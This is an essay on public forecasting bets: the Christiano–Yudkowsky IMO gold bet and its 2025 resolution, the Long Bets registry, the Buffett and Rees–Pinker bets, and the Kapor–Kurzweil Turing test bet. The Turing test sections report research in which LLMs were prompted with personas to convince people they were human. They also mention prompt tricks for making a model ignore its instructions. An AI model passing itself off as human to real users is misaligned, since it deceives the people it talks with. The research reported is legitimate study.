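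The olympiad was only loosely connected to takeoff. Christiano wrote that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and sociological facts, rather than smooth scaling, limit the speed of AI progress. It would also support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

### How they arrived at 8% and 16%

Contestants at the IMO attempt six problems over two days, three each day, and have four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum score of 42. The score needed for gold changes from year to year.

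Christiano first thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of reach and put the probability at 4%. During the discussion, someone mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave it about 8%. Yudkowsky thought 8% was much too low and doubled it to get his "at least 16%". He had no detailed model of olympiad mathematics and said he would need to look into it before going higher.

Christiano then went through ten past papers, imagining how a very good theorem-proving program would do. He judged gold unlikely on four of them, difficult but possible on another four, and possible on the other two. He had forgotten how often four complete solutions out of six are enough for gold, so he raised his probability of gold to 8%. He kept 4% for a separate proposition, that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.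 In those cases he used problem 3 instead, to avoid giving credit for the kinds of problem that are easy for machines.

Commenters objected to the relation between the two numbers for opposite reasons. One thought a machine was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because a problem that is hard for people can be trivial for a machine. For example, a program with the right algebraic tool can prove Problem 3 from 2005 in one line. A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest often considered harder than the IMO, thought gold was much easier. He pointed out that in 2015 a specialized program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems without being close to solving the sixth. The 2025 results fit his description well.

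The log scores work like stakes. Yudkowsky risked 0.13 bits (an eighth, in Christiano's rounding) to win 1, so his break-even probability was 0.13/1.13, or about 11.6%. Each man could expect to gain by his own estimate:

Yudkowsky, at 16%: 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits

Christiano, at 8%: 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits

These are small amounts, though Yudkowsky could have raised the stakes by also giving a probability for the hardest problem, which he never did. If he had given it 16% against Christiano's 4%, he would have stood to win 2 bits and lose about 0.19.

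### What would count as a gold medal

Their original exchange left many details unsettled. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano specified when he would concede in a comment he posted on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would look for a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems to earn gold, with no partial credit. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, and it had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.

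He used "built before the IMO" to mean that the software was written, the computers physically existed, and someone had already chosen the settings for the attempt. A company could not run a hundred systems, or one system a hundred times at full length, and then report the run that won. It could divide its computers among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule picked the answer. If a hundred companies each made one attempt, any success would count.

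Christiano expected companies to grade their own work and would accept the result if it looked defensible to him. If a company made its attempt within a week of the exam, he would also give it the benefit of the doubt about changes to its system. These terms were generous for someone who stood to lose, and they made him the judge of his own bet. The arrangement worked because only reputation was at stake and he was careful with his, but it would not suit two people who don't trust each other.

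### July 2025

OpenAI announced its result first, early on a Saturday, after the contest's closing ceremony. Its experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, without tools or internet access, in two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI arranged its own grading, in which three former IMO medalists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind announced the same result the following Monday. IMO coordinators had graded its solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. Both systems scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

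Google's result met Christiano's test with little dispute. Its 35 points came from five complete solutions at 7 points each, so the rule against partial credit made no difference. The time limit did matter, because Google's systems had taken up to three days on some of the four problems they solved at the 2024 olympiad, which Christiano's terms would not have allowed. In 2025 Google's system finished within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's result relied more on trust, but Christiano had already said he would accept a company's own grading, and he conceded the bet.

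The mathematician Terence Tao objected at the time to reading much into such results. He pointed out that a team of students would do far better if its leader could give them extra days, let them work together, submit only their best solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if it failed. He said he would not comment on a company's self-reported results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest.

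Christiano's terms covered extra time and choosing among solutions, though outsiders had to take the companies' word for much of this. Unreported failures by other companies matter less for this bet than they would for a ranking of AI systems, because the bet was only that some AI would win gold. Such failures would make luck a more likely explanation for the win, but two companies reached the same score in the same week, which makes luck less plausible.

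### Why the wording of similar questions mattered

Several questions about an AI gold medal were open at once, and the same results could resolve them differently. Christiano's version dropped a clause Yudkowsky had objected to, which required the program to be released openly before the exam. Neither company had met that requirement, so the July results could resolve Christiano's version positively, but not a question that kept the clause.

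Some bettors explicitly removed the clause. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023) describes a bet with Michael Vassar on terms similar to those of a Metaculus question, except that a closed program would also count. They named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any disagreement. On those terms, azsantosk appears to have won with the July results.

The deadline caused more confusion. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and had suggested testing it on past problems that the AI had not seen in training. Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the exam. The title of the Manifold market gave the deadline as "by 2025" until July 2024, when its author changed it to "by the end of 2025". The market would resolve positively if either man acknowledged a success, so traders had to guess how each would interpret his own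 words. Some argued about whether a later model winning gold on the 2024 paper would count. Others wondered whether the AI had to work in a formal language, until someone pointed out that Christiano also accepted natural language.

Christiano estimated the effect of some of these differences. If an AI could attempt the 2025 paper at any time until the end of that year, he would have said about 10% instead of 8%. If it could attempt any past paper at any time, he would have gone much higher. Two markets can therefore have different prices solely because their resolution criteria differ, and a reader who compares only the titles will mistake this for a disagreement about AI.

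### Did the medals show progress?

Epoch AI argued against reading much into the medals, mainly because of the difficulty of that year's problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates olympiad problems on the MOHS difficulty scale, on which 50 is "brutal". The five problems the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. An AI of almost any ability between 25 and 50 on the scale would have solved five of the six.

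Earlier results support the claim that AI had already reached this level. In May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof, a specialized Google program, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, solved the problem rated 25 on the 2025 paper in one of four attempts. The method used for each attempt generated many candidate solutions and picked among them.

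Epoch AI pointed out that the experimental models could submit only one answer per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Computers can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so this was evidence that language models could be reliable in a field where mistakes are hard to catch. OpenAI also said that it had used general methods rather than building a system for olympiads. If that is right, how the company reached the score matters more than the score itself, though outsiders could not check the claim.

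The market price suggests that people did learn something. Traders on Manifold put the chance of gold at 45% shortly before the contest, and a commenter reported 93% after OpenAI's announcement. If it had been obvious in June that AI could win gold, traders missed an easy and large profit in play money. Epoch AI is probably right that the medals did not show a new kind of reasoning, but many people who followed the subject had been unsure whether existing abilities would be enough to win gold.

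Problem 6 was combinatorics, so it was the hardest problem under Christiano's definition, and neither system solved it. His main worry in 2021 had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in an easy year. The program that won was a language model, but he was right that hard combinatorics problems would take AI longer to solve. Before the contest, he wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

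Unlike Ehrlich in 1980, he had also written down beforehand what he would conclude if he lost. In 2022 he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He added that the change would be smaller if an AI won gold only in some years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. After the result, one commenter wrote that they had lost track of which views had led to the disagreement about takeoff.

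## How the Long Bets registry works

Long Bets, which the nonprofit Long Now Foundation has run since 2002, collects both stakes when a bet begins. This avoids the problem David Levy had with Edward Kozdrowicki, who could ignore Levy's phone calls because nobody was holding Kozdrowicki's share of the money.

The idea for Long Bets came from two people who almost bet on when electric cars would become the norm. One said in 10 to 20 years and the other in 15 to 25, so they would have needed tighter terms. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, emailed its board about them in May 2001. According to the foundation's history of the project, Brand proposed that the foundation hold the money for such bets, contact the bettors as the date approached, and split the money between them if they could not agree on who had won. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, had made a $1,000 bet in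 1995 against a writer who expected society to collapse by 2020. Business Insider reports that Brand and Kelly launched Long Bets with two grants from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

### From prediction to payout

A bet usually starts as a prediction. The predictor pays $50 and publishes a statement with a date at least two years away, along with an argument for why the subject matters and why the prediction will come true. The foundation must approve the prediction. Once the predictor has accepted a challenger, the two agree on equal stakes. The minimum is now $200 each. It was $1,000 at the launch, according to *Long Bets Foundation* (Finney, 2002).

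Each bettor then names a charity, signs an agreement with the foundation and pays the stake. Long Bets puts the money into its Farsight Fund, which holds shares in a mutual fund. Half of the growth goes to the foundation for running the service, and the other half stays in the pot.

If both bettors are alive at the deadline and agree on who won, that settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. It allows no partial wins, on the theory that this forces people to write clear terms. The foundation then pays the pot to the winner's charity. If that charity no longer exists and the winner has died, the foundation may choose a similar one.

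### Why the winnings go to charity

The foundation says that a bet whose winner keeps the money is illegal gambling throughout the United States. Each stake on Long Bets is therefore legally a donation to the foundation, which the bettor can deduct from taxes immediately. But this means the foundation can't legally guarantee payment to the winner's charity, so bettors have to rely on its wish to protect its reputation.

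The charity rule also means that a bettor gives up her $200 whether she wins or not, and the bet only decides which charity gets it. Suppose she thinks her opponent's charity does half as much good per dollar as her own. If she wins, her charity gets $400. If she loses, his gets $400, which she values as much as giving $200 to hers. Leaving aside investment returns and what he would otherwise have done with his money, she therefore does at least as well by betting as by donating the $200 directly, however unlikely she thinks she is to win. This makes a stake on Long Bets weaker evidence of belief than the same sum in a private bet, though bettors still risk their reputations.

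For a bettor who gives no weight to the other charity, the main cost is the investment income. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, compared making a bet with investing the stake in shares and donating the proceeds later. He guessed that the pot would grow by 3% a year and shares by 7%. After *t* years, each dollar staked on a winning bet gives the charity 2 × 1.03^*t* dollars, while a dollar in shares gives it 1.07^*t*. The break-even probability is then

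*p* = ½ × (1.07 / 1.03)^*t*

which is 54% for a two-year bet, 73% for ten years and 99% for 18. On anything much longer, even a bettor who was certain to win would do more for the charity by buying shares.

The 3% is only a guess, but the foundation's share of the growth is expensive on long bets whatever the fund earns. *Long Term Bets* gives the example of a 30-year bet at the minimum stakes, $400 in total, with returns of about 6% a year. The $400 grows to $2,297, and the foundation's half of the growth is 41% of the final amount.

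### Buffett against the hedge funds

In May 2006 Warren Buffett, the head of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, offered to bet anyone $500,000 that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a collection of hedge funds over ten years. Hedge fund managers charge high fees to try to outdo the market. Nobody accepted until July 2007, when Ted Seides of Protégé Partners wrote to him. Seides gave his side an 85% chance of winning, and the bet was also likely to bring Protégé a lot of publicity.

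Buffett's bet with Protégé ran from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017 and counted returns after all fees. Buffett chose a Vanguard index fund, and Protégé chose five "funds of funds", each of which invests in many hedge funds. Neither side published the names of the five funds of funds, though Buffett saw their yearly audits.

Each side put in about $320,000. The money went into zero-coupon bonds, which pay no interest but return a fixed sum at the end, in this case $1 million (Fortune, 2014). Interest rates then fell, which raised the price of the bonds to almost $1 million by 2012, so keeping them for another five years would have earned almost nothing. Buffett and Protégé agreed to sell them late that year and buy Berkshire Hathaway shares (Fortune, 2013). The amount the charity would receive now depended on the share price of a company Buffett ran, but the change had no effect on who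 would win. The shares were worth $2.22 million when the bet ended (Fortune, 2017).

The pot had grown about 13% a year. The same $640,000 in an S&P 500 fund, the investment Buffett was recommending, would have reached only about $1.19 million by the end of 2016.

In February 2018 Girls Inc. of Omaha, the charity Buffett had chosen, received $2.2 million, not far short of its annual budget of $2.8 million. Under the usual rules, the foundation would have received half of the growth, about $790,000, but the bettors had kept the money out of the Farsight Fund. The best-known Long Bet is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary one earns for charity.

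Protégé led at first. In the crash of 2008 the index fund lost 37% and the funds of funds lost 23.9%, which fitted Seides's argument that hedge funds do better in weak markets. The index fund took the lead in the fifth year and kept it. In its ruling, the Long Now Foundation gives the final returns as 7.1% a year for the index fund and 2.2% for Protégé's funds. The 7.1% looks like a figure for the first nine years, because in February 2017 Buffett had reported a total gain of 85.4%, which is 7.1% a year over nine years. The index fund's annual return over the full decade was probably higher, since American shares rose strongly in 2017.

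Seides conceded in May 2017. He wrote in his concession essay that the S&P 500 had "vastly overperformed" his expectations, and he guessed that he would have better than even odds of winning a second ten-year bet. Gwern replies that the index's performance was historically average, and its 7.1% return is very close to the long-run return Gwern assumes for shares.

Fees explain the result better than luck does. When the bet began, Carol Loomis, a *Fortune* reporter and friend of Buffett's, estimated that investors in a fund of funds keep at most 76% of the hedge funds' gains and also pay about 2.5% of their capital in fees each year. By her figures, a return of 2.2% after fees means the hedge funds earned roughly 6% before fees. They would have had to earn nearly 13% before fees to match the index fund. Fees account for about four of the five percentage points between the two sides.

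### A million casualties and no agreed cause

Unlike the bet between Protégé and Buffett, which compared two audited numbers, the registry's best-known disputed bet required a judgment about what had caused an event. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties inside six months, with those six months beginning by the end of 2020 at the latest. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017. The two stakes seem to have totaled $400, the minimum.

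Hennessy recounts in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* that Rees had staked $1,000 on a similar prediction in 2002. That version required a million deaths, while the later one counted casualties, ideally including people who needed hospital treatment, which made it easier for Rees to win.

Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction and that the known cases had been small. The anthrax letters killed five people, and a leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed 66.

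Covid-19 passed a million casualties well within six months. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker was right if it spread naturally from an animal. The written terms named health bodies whose figures would settle the number of casualties but did not specify how to determine the cause. Pinker (2024) writes in *Betting men* that neither man had expected events to be "so causally ambiguous". They agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory, and that the early scientific consensus for an animal origin was too weak to settle the bet.

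In 2022 they chose a substitute test from Metaculus. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that Covid more likely than not came from a laboratory. None had shown any sign of saying so, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. A speaker at the Hoover Institution noted that most of the reports on Covid's origin had come from intelligence and security agencies, so a list drawn from those agencies could have produced a different winner.

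The Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved "No" in January 2025, which makes Pinker the winner. The foundation does not appear to have issued its own ruling, but under its rules the bettors' agreement is enough to settle the bet.

Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would probably win the bet but put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. Rees also thought the odds now favored a leak. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 1% chance that the agencies would make the statement. Pinker was almost certain to win under the revised terms, even though both bettors thought Rees was more likely to have been right about the substance of the bet.

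The substitute test let the bettors close the bet, though Pinker acknowledged that it left the science unresolved. The test was lopsided because every agency that said nothing counted in his favor. A direct question would not have helped much, since Metaculus resolved *Will it turn out that Covid-19 originated inside a research lab* as "Ambiguous". The bettors could have agreed beforehand to return the stakes, or send them to both charities, if the cause remained in doubt.

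### The case for closing the registry

Gwern recommended in 2017 that the foundation wind Long Bets down. He counted 29 bets in 15 years, nine of them finished. Most dated from the first few years, and people had made only about 0.8 new bets a year since 2005. The 20 unfinished bets had stakes totaling $1,041,800, of which $1,000,000 was for the Buffett bet. At the 3% return he assumed, the other $41,800 would earn about $1,250 a year, and the foundation's half would pay for very little staff time.

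About 207 predictions on the site still had no bet. Gwern thought many of them were absurd or too vague to judge, such as one about time becoming "a polarity between content and context". Of the expired predictions he could judge, more than three times as many had proved false as true. He concluded that someone could have made a considerable profit by betting against everyone.

That profit was out of reach because predictors don't have to accept a challenge. A commenter on Econlib (2010) had already complained about this. Gwern set aside $1,200 and challenged four predictions, including one that self-replicating manufacturing machines would be commonplace by 2020. Only one of the four predictors had shown interest by the time he wrote. Publishing a prediction therefore commits the predictor to very little beyond the $50 fee.

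He also suggested changes in case the foundation preferred to keep the service. It could allow unequal odds, invest in a stock index fund, reject bad predictions, and perhaps make predictors pay their minimum stake in advance. In brief replies to his emails, Long Now said it would keep his list of bad predictions in mind if it ever updated the site, and that it planned to publish a review of the Farsight Fund's performance at the end of 2017.

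The programmer who wrote the original software gave a fuller defense in a comment on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, speaking only for himself. He accepted the financial analysis but said that nobody makes a Long Bet to raise more money for charity. He said the purpose is clear, accountable prediction, and that the sum was negligible for Buffett. This answers the complaint about returns fairly well, but not the complaint about the small number of bets, since a registry that takes one or two a year holds very few people to account.

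Gwern's count seems to be the latest detailed one, but the registry still takes bets. IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed* (2026) reports a $1,000 bet between Shermer and the astronomer Avi Loeb on whether scientific bodies will confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by the end of 2030. Particle.news' *Avi Loeb Accepts Michael Shermer's $1,000 Long Bets Challenge on Alien Confirmation* says that Loeb wins only if at least two of three named American institutions affirm such a discovery. Here too, silence favors one side, in this case Shermer's, but an institution that had made the discovery would be unlikely to keep it secret.

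Few of the registered bets concern AI. One, with $2,000 at stake in total, is on whether commercial passengers will "routinely fly in pilotless planes" by 2030. Airlines still put pilots in the cockpit, so the skeptic looks likely to win. If the result were closer, it could depend on whether a few regular routes count as routine, or whether a plane steered from the ground counts as pilotless.

A prediction still open to challengers in 2017 had a similar weakness. Its author said that no fully autonomous car would be "marketed to the general public by 2025", and Gwern gave that a 20% chance of being right. By the end of 2025 people in several American cities could buy a ride in a driverless car but could not buy the car, so whether the prediction was right depends on what "marketed" means. The registry's first bet, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is also the largest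 of its AI bets. Its $20,000 made up nearly half of the money that Gwern found outside the Buffett bet.

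## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, predicted on Long Bets that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, bet that one would, and the detailed terms give him until the end of that year. The stakes total $20,000, at Long Bets' usual even odds. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he helped found. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

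The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in a 1950 paper to replace the question of whether machines can think with something more definite. A judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and with one or more people, known as foils. The computer and the foils all try to convince the judge that they are human, and the computer passes if judges can't reliably tell that it is a machine. Turing left many details open, such as how skilled the judges should be, and Kurzweil later wrote that he and Kapor needed months to agree on the details of their bet.

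### Brains, bodies and books

Each man argued his case in an essay on the bet's page, *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kurzweil split the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he estimated that a whole brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. Computing power had grown exponentially through five successive technologies, and he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach this figure before 2020.

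Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, or working out how it functions in enough detail to copy it. He wrote that scientists had already done this for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells could map its connections from inside. He thought the brain's design was manageable because the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information. He expected that the finished machine would still have to learn, but could do so quickly by reading all human literature and millions of websites.

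Kapor thought this education would fail. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that much of what they know about sensation and emotion is tacit, so nobody has written it down. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and a smart judge would expose the machine by asking about the most human things. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, because that depends on recalling facts. He also doubted that the brain works like a computer, and pointed out that the field had been too optimistic before, notably in the investment boom and bust of the 1980s.

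In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people. He also granted that a computer has no human past, so to pass as human it would have to invent one and keep it consistent. Because this is hard even for people, he argued, the machine would need to surpass human intelligence.

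Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, now come closest to passing the test. They learned to converse from huge amounts of text, which Kurzweil had expected to help only after a machine had mastered basic language. Supercomputers reached his hardware figure well before 2020, but nobody copied a brain to get the software. Kapor had good reason to doubt Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain, but he seems to have underestimated how much of human experience people have written down.

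### The committee and the interviews

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives them in full. A committee of three adjudicates. Kurzweil or his nominee takes one seat, Kapor or his nominee takes another, and those two choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone who holds a middle position. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with a person who shares the views in his essay. This is a sensible precaution because Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and Kapor 79.

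The committee writes the detailed procedures, which are meant mainly to prevent cheating. It also chooses three judges and three human foils, who should be strangers to the judges. In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, which takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. A session tests a single computer and has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews.

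The foils must try to seem human. Neither they nor the computer has to tell the truth, so the computer may invent a childhood, a job and a family.

Kurzweil, any other committee member or the foundation can call a session before the deadline and choose the computer to be tested. If Kurzweil or another committee member calls one before the final session in 2029, that person must pay for it or raise the money, and the foundation need not run more than two of these early sessions. The rules do not specify who pays for the final session. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029, so he has no financial reason to call or help fund a session.

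Kapor and Kurzweil can change a rule by agreement, but only if they find it inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make such changes without him.

### The vote and the ranking

After the interviews, each judge marks each of the four candidates as human or machine. The computer passes this part if at least two of the three judges mark it as human. Suppose it fools each judge independently with probability *q*. It fools exactly two of them with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*) and all three with probability *q*³, so its chance of passing the vote is

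*P* = 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

The panel magnifies any tendency for the computer to succeed or fail. When *q* is 50%, *P* is also 50%, but a computer that fools a judge 80% of the time passes 90% of the time, and one that fools a judge 20% of the time passes 10% of the time. The judges' verdicts would not be fully independent, because all three interview the same computer and could notice the same flaw. If they always agreed, the chance of passing would be *q*.

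The vote alone would be a fairly easy test. The judges will presumably know that one of the four candidates is a computer. If they can't tell which, and each picks one at random as the machine, each judge has a three in four chance of marking the computer as human, and the computer passes the vote 84% of the time. A lenient judge could also mark all four candidates as human, since the rules do not require anyone to find a machine.

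The ranking test makes up for this. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils. The computer has to pass both tests, so if two judges mark everyone as human but rank the computer last, it passes the vote but fails overall. Without ties, even a perfect imitation would finish in the top two of four only half the time. Ties count in the computer's favor and improve its chances somewhat.

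### What the rules leave open

The rules require at least three trials but do not state how many the computer must pass. The table shows how much this could matter by applying the formula for the vote to three independent trials. It ignores the ranking test, and including it would lower every figure.

| Chance of fooling one judge | Passes one given trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least two of three | Passes all three |
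|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 73% | 28% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 60% | 65% | 96% | 72% | 27% |
| 80% | 90% | over 99% | 97% | 72% |

A computer that fools 60% of judges would almost certainly win the bet for Kurzweil if one successful trial is enough, and would probably lose it if all three have to succeed. The committee should decide how many successes are required before anyone sees a result.

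The definition of "Human", which applies to the judges, the foils and the committee, is also a problem. It covers only biological people whose intelligence "has not been enhanced" by machine intelligence, including through an external computer. Read literally in 2026, it could exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work, possibly including both bettors. The sensible interpretation is that nobody may use such help during the interviews. That would also prevent judges from running the answers through detection software.

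The rules also set no standard for the judges' skill. In their essays, Kapor assumes a smart judge who is determined to expose the computer, and Kurzweil assumes a competent one, but the committee only has to use its "best judgment" when choosing judges. It could appoint AI researchers or people who have never thought about the subject.

Finally, a computer can fail by outperforming a person. If a judge asks for the product of two six-digit numbers, the computer has to get it wrong in a believable way, because most people couldn't work it out in their heads. In a discussion under Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader recalled someone's argument that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory because a machine was obviously smarter than a person. The trader disagreed, since Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely. That seems right, and Kurzweil accepted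 the same difficulty in 2002. But a failure in 2029 would then be poor evidence that computers lack human-level intelligence, which Kurzweil wanted the test to measure.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 people from around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet, after the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test at an event in London. Thirty judges each held five pairs of five-minute chats, with one chat in each pair being with a program and the other with a person.

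Eugene posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa and fooled 10 of the 30 judges, according to Communications of the ACM. The organizers' pass mark was "more than 30%", so Eugene needed to fool at least 10. They took the figure from Turing's paper, which predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. Turing was forecasting progress and probably did not mean the figure as a pass mark.

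Kurzweil (2014) turned down the congratulations and called the claim premature in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*. He objected that five minutes gave naive judges too little time, and that having the chatbot play a child who is not a native English speaker in effect restricted the conversation. When he chatted with Eugene himself, he asked how many marbles are in a bowl if someone puts in two and then two more, and Eugene answered "Not too many." It also repeated itself word for word and kept asking where he lived after he had answered.

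Other people who tried the program had the same experience. Aaronson reports in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that when he asked how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4." *No, the Turing test has not been passed* (2014) traces such evasions to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords and turned the user's statements into questions. Eugene Goostman posed as a boy, whose age and poor English gave it an excuse for odd replies.

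Kurzweil's rules would have allowed this persona, because they let every candidate invent a history. The bet relies on two-hour interviews and the ranking against three foils to expose a program like Eugene. Even if Eugene could have kept fooling one judge in three for two hours, it would have had only a 26% chance of passing the vote in a single trial.

Kapor agreed that nothing had changed. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test was rigorous enough to settle the bet, he answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil had little to lose by rejecting a claim that plainly fell short of the bet's terms. But his public objections to short chats and naive judges also apply to a much stronger result.

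### The San Diego experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments at the University of California San Diego that were first described in a 2025 preprint. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which one was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. They completed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

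Jones and Bergen tested the LLMs with two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The "persona" version also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. They repeated the experiment with 15-minute chats and 205 new Prolific participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

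The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the AI system as the human.

| System | Persona | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | – |
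| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators in the five-minute games picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, and LLaMa with the persona 56% of the time. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the human, so all three models with the persona passed by their standard.

This is much better evidence than the Reading event. The interrogators compared the AI system directly with a person, and they usually recognized ELIZA, so they were not just guessing. Kapor's main argument was that judges would expose a computer by asking about human experience, but such questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training text contains plenty of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried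 standard tricks for making an LLM ignore its instructions.

The study doesn't settle the bet, because no committee appointed the judges and no foundation ran a session. The conditions were also much easier for the machine. The bet gives a judge two hours with each candidate, while even the study's longer games gave an interrogator only 15 minutes to split between two candidates. Putting GPT-4.5's 73% into the formula for the vote gives an 82% chance of passing, but this assumes that expert judges with two hours would do as badly as students with five minutes.

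Judges may well do better with more time. In the five-minute games, interrogators were more successful against LLaMa when the game lasted longer. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's success rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, though that difference could be due to chance. The students were also harder to fool than the Prolific participants. LLaMa's success rate was 20 percentage points lower with them, so the committee's choice of judges could decide the bet. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work.

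The 73% suggests that a practiced judge could do better. Interrogators who were wrong 73% of the time would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict, so they must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but misread it. Judges who practiced with feedback might learn to read it correctly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic of AI capabilities, makes a harsher criticism in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He thinks the test measures human gullibility and that the persona is a trick like Eugene's. He adds that fooling people briefly doesn't show that a system could fool a trained judge for hours. He is right about that, and Kurzweil had said much the same in 2014. His complaint about the persona is a weaker argument about the bet, since the bet's terms allow personas. Marcus also writes that ELIZA beat ChatGPT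 when ChatGPT had no persona, but Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between them.

The persona affects what a pass would mean. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen said the models won by making humanlike mistakes and were less good at working out for themselves what would seem human. He and Jones now regard the test mainly as a measure of humanlikeness. Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. His rules may still be strict enough to require such intelligence, but nobody has tried them.

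### Where the bet stands in 2026

The bet is still open. Its page showed no result in April 2026, and no official session appears to have taken place. Training an AI to lie well enough to pass is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although one trader in the *AGI When?* discussion thought nobody would ever do it. In the San Diego results, a page of instructions was enough to make existing models pose as people for 15 minutes. Lack of interest in the test may be a bigger problem. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research center at the University of Cambridge, observes that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, so a session may depend on someone who cares about the bet itself.

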